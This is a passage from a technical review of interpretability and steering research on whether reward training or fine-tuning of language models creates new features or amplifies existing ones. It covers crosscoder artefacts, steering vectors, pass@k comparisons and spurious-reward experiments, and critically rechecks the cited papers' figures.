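A relative norm of 1 does not prove that the base model lacks a feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the penalty on vector length can produce this value for a feature that both models have.

A crosscoder can make a feature look absent from the base model when it is only weaker there, an error called complete shrinkage. On tokens where the contempt feature's score is 1, it contributes a vector of length 0.3 to the base model's activations. If the crosscoder reproduces a length of d, the squared error is (0.3 − d)² and the penalty is βd. With β = 0.6, their sum is smallest at d = 0, so the base vector disappears. The same calculation shortens the policy's vector from 1.2 to 0.9. The relative norm is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, even though the base model has the feature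 at a quarter of the policy's strength.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can store the feature as one shared entry, or as two entries that are active on the same tokens, one for each model. The penalty is the same either way, because it adds up the lengths of the vectors. If the crosscoder learns two entries, one of them has a relative norm of 1 and appears to be new.

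Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations. They found the multiple of the feature's vector that best fits those activations, did the same for the trained model, and divided the first multiple by the second. This ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the trained model has and near 1 for one equally present in both. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, a standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

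Their remedy is a crosscoder that keeps only the highest-scoring features across a batch of text and has no penalty on length. Most of the features it labelled as specific to the chat model passed the test, and they also mattered more for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions early in a response, while adding the less specific half closed 6%.

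Shi and colleagues used the kind of penalty that causes these artefacts. The artefacts create false new features, so they may account for some of the many features that supervised fine-tuning appeared to add, but they cannot explain why reinforcement learning appeared to add so few. Shrinkage is most likely when a feature is much weaker in one model than in the other, so a method that changes the strength of existing features more would also appear to add more new ones.

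Even without the penalty, a crosscoder can make a reused feature look new. Suppose the base model represents contempt only after words like "dreadful", while the policy already represents it after "This movie was". The crosscoder has only one score per feature and token, so it cannot show that contempt is active in one model and inactive in the other. It can reproduce the difference with an extra entry that points in the policy's contempt direction and has no base vector. This entry has a relative norm of 1, as a new feature would, even though training has only changed when an old feature is active. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation that they could not resolve. Comparing the vector of each apparently new feature with the directions already in the base model's dictionary would catch the simplest cases.

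Even when a crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for each model, many features in the reserved parts still correspond to concepts that both models share, according to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026). *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which introduces this design, provides evidence that it isolates model-specific features better than a standard crosscoder.

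### The learning rate

Supervised fine-tuning may also have changed the models more because it used a higher learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update. Shi and colleagues used 0.00005 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning.

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, made a similar comparison with the same two learning rates. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on school-level maths problems. One learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and a smaller one for the required format. The other learned to imitate solutions by DeepSeek R1, a much larger model.

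| Test | Before training | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning, one pass | After supervised fine-tuning, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 35% | 40% | 32% | 42% |
| School maths (GSM8k) | 80% | 78% | 73% | 56% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62% | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 68% | 47% | 22% | 33% |

GRPO did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but it still lowered the instruction-following score by 21 points. The KL divergence from the original model grew slowly under GRPO, whereas under supervised fine-tuning it rose early and levelled off much higher. GRPO also changed the weight matrices less, by about 0.001 to 0.0014 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for supervised fine-tuning.

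The changes were therefore roughly 40 to 50 times as large under supervised fine-tuning as under GRPO, and the learning rate was 50 times as high. Rajani and colleagues call the learning rate an important confound. They tried a higher one for GRPO, but training became unstable and the model ended up worse than before. Their starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which may also have left GRPO less to change.

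GRPO and supervised fine-tuning both made their largest changes to the matrices that control which earlier tokens a model attends to. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the feed-forward networks in the middle layers, which earlier research links to factual knowledge. Rajani and colleagues suspected that these changes caused the loss of general knowledge, so they repeated supervised fine-tuning with those networks frozen. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose from 25% to 36%, but the general-knowledge score did not recover. Rajani and colleagues say in the paper's subtitle that GRPO amplifies existing capabilities while supervised fine-tuning replaces them. They based this interpretation on test scores, outputs and weights, and did not examine features.

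The study by Shi and colleagues does examine features, but the learning rates make it hard to attribute the difference to the type of training. The text used to train their crosscoders may also have widened the difference. Half of it was reasoning by DeepSeek R1, which is probably closer to the solutions the supervised models imitated than to the reinforcement-learning models' own answers. Features for that style of reasoning would then have been active often and easy for the crosscoders to learn. A fairer test would compare models that perform equally well on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for outputs, and would include text from each model in the crosscoders' training data.

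### Do a few features carry the improvement?

Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind the improvement outside maths. For each of five question-answering tests, they selected the questions the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They compared the two models' feature scores at the last token and kept features whose average increase was more than 20% of the largest increase on that test. Fifty features met this condition on all five tests in Qwen3-4B, and 16 did in Qwen2.5-7B.

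The researchers then set these features to zero in the trained model and, separately, to a fixed high value in the base model. The table gives the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points. The first column adds the accuracy expected from random guessing. The researchers did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

| Test | Guessing | Qwen3-4B, removed from trained model | Qwen3-4B, amplified in base model | Qwen2.5-7B, removed from trained model | Qwen2.5-7B, amplified in base model |
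|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 25% | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | 25% | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 50% | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the features cause the improvement, and that the base model already has the necessary knowledge but does not normally activate it. Their experiment is not strong evidence for reuse, because it cannot distinguish these features from any others. They selected questions on which the trained model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance that changes some answers can only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's.

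Random guessing could produce many of the gains. If amplifying the features only made the base model guess, its accuracy on four-option questions would rise from 0% to 25%. If it made the model choose randomly among the three options other than its original wrong answer, accuracy would rise to 33%. On LogiQA and PIQA, the tests meant to show that the features work on new tasks, none of the gains exceeded the guessing rate. Several gains on the original five tests did exceed it, most clearly the 55.6-point gain on SciQ. But Shi and colleagues do not report how many questions each figure is based on. The figures 55.6% and 44.4% equal five ninths and four ninths, which may indicate a small sample.

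Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control that changes the same number of randomly chosen features by similar amounts to check whether the effects are smaller. Another useful check would be to run the interventions on questions that the base model got right and the trained model got wrong. If the features improve answers, removing them should not help the trained model on those questions, whereas an arbitrary disturbance would.

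In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) show that an intervention can raise a score without targeting any particular feature, which is why a control matters. They studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. When they replaced the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's approximation of them, the share of responses that called a suitable tool rose from 19% to 50% on average. It rose with all 48 crosscoders they trained.

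The tests are also all multiple-choice, which makes the overlap between them less surprising, because the shared features may relate to choosing among listed options. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing among five options, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% without any extra training. The smaller model could probably answer more of the questions than its score suggests, but had trouble with the test's answer format.

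The method of scoring features could increase the overlap. The crosscoder's encoder was trained on both models' activations together, but Shi and colleagues gave it each model's activations separately for this comparison. If the encoder computes a feature mainly from the trained model's activations, that feature will score higher for the trained model on every test, even when the two models' activations are identical.

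### Features that a crosscoder misses

The small number of new features after reinforcement learning could also mean that the crosscoders missed some. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 hardly affects the average reconstruction error, so a crosscoder may not learn to represent it. A narrow reward may produce features that are active this rarely.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a narrow behaviour. One model had learned false facts about baking, and another gave hints about a secret word without revealing it. The best earlier crosscoder design found a feature responsible for the behaviour in six of the models, and the new design found one in all ten. The new design adds a term to the training objective for reconstructing the difference between the original and fine-tuned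 models' activations, and only features outside the shared part of the dictionary can contribute to that term. It also trains partly on responses written by each model, in which the effects of fine-tuning are more common.

Because a method that searches harder for differences might find some that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the relative norms were between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method reported no false differences. However, none of the ten fine-tuned models was trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not run Minder and colleagues' test for features that the base model already has. In the baking case, adding the recovered direction to the original model made it endorse a false claim about oven temperature that it had previously rejected. A base model can therefore respond to a direction that a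 crosscoder assigns mainly to the trained model.

Even the improved crosscoder of Minder and colleagues left much of the difference between models unexplained. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations it failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the model's behaviour as the part it reconstructed. A count of new features misses anything in the part that was not reconstructed.

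The tool-calling model has one of the better candidates for a feature that reinforcement learning added. Shportko and colleagues used a crosscoder with a part reserved for the trained model, and in that part they found a feature that responds to the layout of a tool call, including the marker that opens it. Amplifying this feature in the trained model raised the share of suitable tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. When they passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, the base model named a suitable tool in 6.8% of its responses on average, up from zero, but never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the two models partly share the ability to choose a tool, while the exact format depends on features specific to the trained model.

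The shared part of the dictionary also contained some of the ability. Amplifying 38 of its features raised the share of suitable tool calls by 62.5 percentage points, nearly as much as amplifying the single reserved feature. The base model's 6.8% is also hard to interpret, because the crosscoders learned from both models together and may have passed on some of what the trained model had learned. Shportko and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning gave the model an ability it entirely lacked. They did not test whether the base model could produce correct tool calls with a prompt designed to elicit them.

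## Can the trained behaviour be produced by activating features in the base model?

A crosscoder can show which features the base and trained models share, but not whether the base model would behave like the trained one if the right features were active. Steering the base model tests this more directly.

Suppose a researcher adds a direction to the activations after the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers, and the model starts writing the same scathing reviews as a copy trained with a reward for negativity. The remaining six layers have their original weights, so they could already turn those activations into scathing reviews. Training only had to produce the activations. It may have done this by creating a new feature in the earlier layers that determines when the model is scathing, which steering would not reveal. Successful steering is also weaker evidence when the direction is added near the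 output, because there it does little more than make certain tokens more likely.

The toxicity experiment that changed the activity of 55% of units by 1% tested whether activating features in the base model can produce the trained behaviour. The tool-call experiment did not test this, because Shportko and colleagues steered the trained model.

### Correct answers in a prescribed format

Du and colleagues ran the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The reward was 1 for a correct numerical answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. They saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps of GRPO and trained one sparse autoencoder, with 12,288 features, on activations from all of them. Using the same autoencoder throughout matters because retraining one changes its features even when the language model is frozen, according to *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous data release.

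Only about ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting and arithmetic operators. The largest change in any feature's average score was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the end of the model's 28 layers. Some growth with depth is expected, because each layer adds its own changes to those from earlier layers. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, before the first checkpoint after the start, although the paper calls the drift gradual.

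Du and colleagues scored the answers in three ways to separate format from mathematics. Strict accuracy, like the reward, requires the right number in the right wrapper. Format-blind accuracy requires only the right number. The third score is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, whether or not the number is correct. On one problem, the base model correctly got 7 but left out the wrapper, so it failed the strict test and passed the format-blind one. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the wrapper.

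The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations at layer 27, at several strengths.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-blind accuracy | Answers with a valid wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base model, steered at strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Base model, steered at strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
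| Base model, steered at strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Base model, steered at strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| Trained model | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At strength 10, the steered model matched the trained one. Steering along random directions did not produce the same peak. Strict accuracy is roughly format-blind accuracy multiplied by the rate of using the wrapper (0.333 × 0.600 = 0.200), and most of its increase came from more answers using the wrapper. The change in format-blind accuracy could be noise, since the 95% intervals overlap (0.203 to 0.361 for the base model and 0.255 to 0.422 for the steered one). All the scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If that was the test size, the steered model got two more problems right than the trained one under strict scoring.

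This is good evidence that the base model could already produce the rewarded format, but limited evidence about the underlying mechanisms, because few layers remain after layer 27. The base model had also already been trained to follow instructions, so it may have learned some of its formatting habits then rather than in pretraining.

### Checking the paper's claims

According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the scores give a higher figure. Strict accuracy rose by 0.142 with steering and by 0.125 with training, so steering recovered 114% of the gain. It recovered 115% of the gain for the wrapper and 175% for format-blind accuracy, where steering solved seven extra problems and training solved four. Dividing the steered gain of 0.142 by the trained model's accuracy of 0.175 gives 81%, but that is not a share of the gain.

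The abstract also describes a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, using a setup where the features are known by construction, but the paper reports no results from it. The paper's evidence that training mostly strengthens existing features therefore comes from the maths experiments, where nobody knows the full list of features beforehand.

Another limitation is that the dictionary left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end. This does not undermine the steering result, which depends on what the model wrote, but the unexplained variance could contain new features. Du and colleagues also trained the dictionary on the last token of each prompt but used it to interpret features on the tokens the model generated, where it may work less well.

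A dictionary with poor reconstruction may still capture the features that matter for behaviour. Across their 48 crosscoders, Shportko and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between reconstruction error and the gain in correct tool calls. But individual features depend on the choice of dictionary. When Du and colleagues compared different types of sparse dictionary, the closest matches among the strengthened directions had a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The general pattern, with formatting features strengthened and content features weakened, appeared in all five types they tried, so it is more reliable than the name or exact score of any one feature.

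### Arithmetic is harder to switch on

The same study contains evidence against the idea that training simply turns on a few fixed directions. Du and colleagues selected a small set of features linked to arithmetic, partly by looking for ones that were strong in the base model's rare correct solutions. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its format-blind accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on school maths and from 0.208 to 0.117 on competition maths. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.008, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. The trained model therefore relied on the arithmetic features.

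Activating them in the base model helped little. Adding their directions did not reproduce the gain from training. Holding their scores at a fixed value worked slightly better, but at the best value it raised accuracy by only 0.06, whereas reinforcement learning raised it by about 0.34. (That gain is ten times the format-blind gain in the formatting experiment, so it must come from a different run or a different way of scoring.)

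Timing may explain the failure. The trained model kept the arithmetic features active throughout a solution, while in the base model their activity faded. Setting each feature to a fixed score also keeps it active, but does not let its activity rise and fall as the calculation requires. Keeping an existing feature active for longer counts as reuse, but the mechanism that keeps it active may be new, and the experiment did not test for it.

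Longer training also seems to have improved the model's mathematics. Accuracy had levelled off because the learning rate was falling, so Du and colleagues restarted from that point with a constant rate and trained for 2,000 more steps. Format-blind accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model, and 98% of answers had a valid wrapper. If this test also used 120 problems, the trained model solved 13 more than the base model, and chance would produce a difference that large slightly less than one time in ten. Scores also vary between tests, as the base model scored 0.275 in the steering experiment.

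Worked examples in the prompt also change a model's activations without changing its weights. In a separate evaluation, examples raised the base model's accuracy on school maths from 0.396 to 0.748, compared with 0.760 for the trained model without examples. On competition maths they raised it from 0.360 to 0.452, compared with 0.614 for the trained model. Examples recovered 97% of the gain from training on school maths but only 36% on competition maths. The rest of the gain may still involve existing features that the examples did not activate.

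### Training only constant vectors

Du and colleagues trained the whole model first and looked for useful directions afterwards. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) instead froze all the original weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which the model adds to the activations of every token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they trained 28 vectors of 1,536 numbers each, or about 43,000 numbers instead of 1.5 billion. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the prescribed box. The table gives percentage accuracy when training and testing used the same kind of problem.

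| Model | School maths: before training | All weights trained | Vectors only | Competition maths: before training | All weights trained | Vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 |

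The vectors recovered 80% to 116% of the gain from full training. Sinii and colleagues assume that a constant vector cannot create new features, so they take this as evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills.

That assumption is close to correct, but a constant vector can make a unit detect a new combination of features. Suppose a unit receives an input of 1 from each of two features that is present, and becomes active when its total input exceeds 0.5. Either feature alone activates it. If a constant vector lowers the total by 1, the unit becomes active only when both features are present. The vector cannot change which features feed into the unit or which direction the unit adds to the output, so it is much less able than full training to create something new.

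Some of the gains come from answer format. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on school maths before training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), another language model graded the answers, and the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 51.9% of the problems in the same collection. The prompts may also have differed, but much of the jump from 0.6% to 73.8% probably comes from putting answers in the box. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more informative because that model already scored 66% before training, and the vectors still matched full training.

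In a later study from the same laboratory, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector at one layer at a time and found that this could produce most of the improvement gained by training all the weights. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% accuracy on six maths tests when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Training all its weights raised this to 43.8%, training vectors at every layer to 42.9%, and training one vector in a middle layer to about 40%.

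A vector added at the last layer raised the score to 29.4%, achieving about half of the gain from full training. It mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, the untrained model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain and roughly a third of the gain from full training. This opening word is a surface pattern that seems to lead the model into a more productive kind of answer.

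Part of the improvement also came from less random output. Without any vector, the untrained Qwen model scored 24.8% instead of 14.3% when it always chose its most probable token. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same change raised the score from 11.7% to 21.5%, two thirds of the way to the 26.4% that full training achieved with random sampling. Training on a reward can raise a model's score by making its output less random, without using any particular feature in a new way.

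Vectors trained at different layers often worked about equally well but had different effects inside the model. The change an early vector caused at a later layer was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained at that later layer. Different interventions can therefore produce similar scores, so the success of one does not show that full training changes the model in the same way.

### Why a failed attempt means little

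Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) fitted constant vectors to imitate specific image generators that others had trained by reinforcement learning (*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*). The vectors were the same for every prompt, so the frozen base model had to supply everything specific to a request, such as the words to draw on a sign. The vectors still recovered 90% to 96% of the reward gain in six image models. Although these are not language models, the experiment compares two methods of finding a vector, both of which researchers also use on language models.

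Researchers usually find steering vectors by subtracting the base model's average activations from the trained model's. For a reward for drawing text correctly, these vectors recovered 21.5% of the gain from training, while fitted vectors recovered 94.4%. Nearly all of the fitted vectors' benefit came from the part at right angles to the average difference. A researcher who had tried only averaging might have concluded that the base model lacked the ability. Du and colleagues also chose their formatting features by average change, so they could have overlooked directions with a small average change and a large effect.

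An experiment can also miss a real effect if the steering is too strong or the scoring too narrow. In an earlier analysis, Du and colleagues steered their model too strongly and measured only accuracy that ignored format, and they concluded that the formatting features were useless or harmful. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that some concepts could not be steered at all and that some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Steering vectors also generalised less well to behaviour the model did not normally show, which is the kind of behaviour at issue when a reward makes a rare behaviour common.

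### Letting the trained model decide when

If the trained model uses abilities the base model already has, but at better moments, adding a constant vector to the base model should recover only part of the improvement. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by using the trained model to determine when each ability was used and the base model to generate the text. They first used a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features to sort the sentences in a trained model's solutions into kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then fitted one vector for each kind of step to make the base model continue as the trained model would.

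During a test, both models read the same text. If they predict the same next token, the base model writes it. If they disagree, the trained model's activations determine the kind of step, and the vector for that kind of step steers the base model, which then chooses the token. A small extra network sets the steering strength.

This combination recovered 76% of the gap in scores between the base and trained models, averaged over three maths tests and four models trained by reinforcement learning. The vectors acted on only 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's solutions, the paper reports a recovery of 11%, but this matches its scores only if the average includes a fifth model that had both kinds of training. The four models trained only by imitation average 8.5%.

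This contrast probably doesn't just reflect how much each model had improved, because it appears between two 32-billion-weight models that improved by almost the same amount. Both were trained from Qwen2.5-32B, which solved about 61% of a set of competition problems. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 95.8%, and the one trained by imitation solved 97.5%. Steering raised the base model's score to 81.8% in the reinforcement learning case and to 66.4% in the imitation case. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of fitting vectors may work less well for imitation, in which case the contrast would be weaker evidence about what each kind of training teaches.

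They also ran controls that some other steering studies lack, on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the tests. Choosing the kind of step at random lowered this to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse than it was with no steering. With random positions, the smaller model lost all of the gain, and the larger one kept 28%. The gain therefore depended on both which directions the method used and when it applied them.

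This is stronger evidence for reuse than a last-layer vector provides, because the directions are applied about 37% of the way through the network and most of the base model's layers still have to process them. But the trained model processed every token and determined where to apply them. If reinforcement learning had built a new feature for recognising a likely mistake, the combined system would have used it, and the experiment would not have revealed this. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Their experiment supports the claim that the base model already has these abilities, but leaves open whether the timing depends on old features or new ones.

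### An old direction with a new effect

A base model can also have a feature without being able to use it to produce the trained behaviour. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution, often writing "Wait", and tries something else. Their trained model was a Llama-3.1-8B given supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek R1's solutions, so the result applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

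Ward and colleagues ran both models on the trained model's solutions and recorded activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. From these they subtracted each model's average activation over all the solutions to get one direction per model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the trained model at layer 10 made the trained model backtrack much more often, about as often as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried.

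Converting the direction straight into token scores gave no notable boost to "wait" or "but", so it did not simply promote the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents something more abstract, which the base model uses for another purpose and which training connected to backtracking. In the two-word example, this would mean that the feature was already active but its weight on the output was zero. Training reused a feature the base model already had, but steering the base model produces no backtracking because the connection is new.

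The evidence covers one trained model, and the direction is only part of the mechanism. The direction was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Adding random noise to the activations also made "Wait" more common, though much less than the direction did. The model may therefore have several triggers for backtracking, some of which might be new.

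## When does reward training teach something the base model could not do?

Researchers can look for abilities that a base model doesn't normally show by steering it, or by sampling from it many times without steering. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, training only has to make such answers more common, but training may have added something if the base model never solves it.

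The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If each sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples (its pass@256). When pass@k is averaged over several problems, which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of samples per problem. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one sample, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. The base model overtakes it at 14 samples, and at 256 the base model reaches 99.7% while the trained model stays at 50%.

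### Does the base model catch up?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, it mainly compares Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions of the same models trained by GRPO to give correct answers. The trained models did better with a few samples per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On one test, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 samples. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

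Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 difficult school-maths problems that the base model had solved, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The pass@k curves of the base and trained models also crossed on programming problems, where it is much harder to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

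They also used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, to check how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. The solutions looked like ones the base model would readily write. But this check covered only two problems, and an average can hide an unlikely step that the solution depends on. A token with a probability of one in a million under the base model raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%.

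Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the reward-trained model can solve. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. They give strong evidence that ordinary reward training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, at least on these tests. Less varied output explains part of the narrowing, but the reward-trained model still fell behind the base model when they raised its sampling randomness to match.

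*ProRL* (2025) reports the opposite result after training a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer. On some tasks, the base model failed on every sample, while the trained model succeeded every time. The base model's chance of success may not be zero, since a model that succeeds about 1% of the time could still fail 256 times in a row. But a rise from 1% or less to 100% is much larger than the changes Yue and colleagues saw, so the length of training and the choice of tasks are likely reasons for the disagreement.

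### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, even a poor reward might bring them out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with weaker or meaningless ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in a standard maths test.

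| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing (half of all answers, chosen at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues identified one existing habit, which was writing Python code that the model could not run. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with the weak and meaningless rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Under random rewards, the share peaked at 95.6%. If accuracy within each kind of answer had stayed the same, that increase from 65% would have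 added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, or roughly half of the gain.

Shao and colleagues produced part of the gain without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%. They also trained it with a reward for any answer containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of its answers used code, and accuracy rose. Rewarding the word led the model to solve problems with code because the two went together in this model. The same reward gave other models little benefit, and forcing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to start with the Python sentence lowered its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

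Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops updates to a token once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so clipping can only block its decreases, whereas a token with a probability of 0.02 can reach the limit in both directions. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so clipping favors tokens that were already likely. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse by chance.

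*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the output is. Sinii and colleagues found that less varied output alone can raise the same Qwen model's score.

Memorised answers are another possible source of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems in pretraining. Results on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data were collected, give this some support. On that test, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that certain layers switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counted questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it set out to show. Chandak,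 Goel and Prabhu object that many such studies start from baseline scores that are too low. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a few worked examples.

All these explanations involve some kind of reuse, but the gain from a meaningless reward depends on the model. Most Llama and OLMo models in the study gained nothing from the random and incorrect rewards, or got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards did help a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though it almost never used code on them. Using code is therefore only one of the habits that training can amplify.

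The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3. Qwen improved with 100 maths prompts but not with 10,000 general ones. With 100 maths prompts, OLMo 3's accuracy on school maths fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions hardly changed. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three collapsed. Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever the model usually does, which helps only if what it usually does is correct. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3, which was usually correct before training and so should have stayed accurate. The two sets of prompts differ in both size and breadth, so either could explain the contrast.

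### Which habit wins when the pretraining data are known

The contents of Qwen's pretraining data are not public. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on mathematical text and collections of solved problems. Each collection has a recognisable format. TinyGSM contains short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1 contains code in a different layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary English. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to school-maths problems and tracked which format the models used.

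In every mixture tested, one format took over, usually within the first pass through the training problems and at the same time as the largest rise in accuracy. In a small model pretrained on all three collections, it was the TinyGSM format. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 samples (pass@64) fell slightly by the end of training, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

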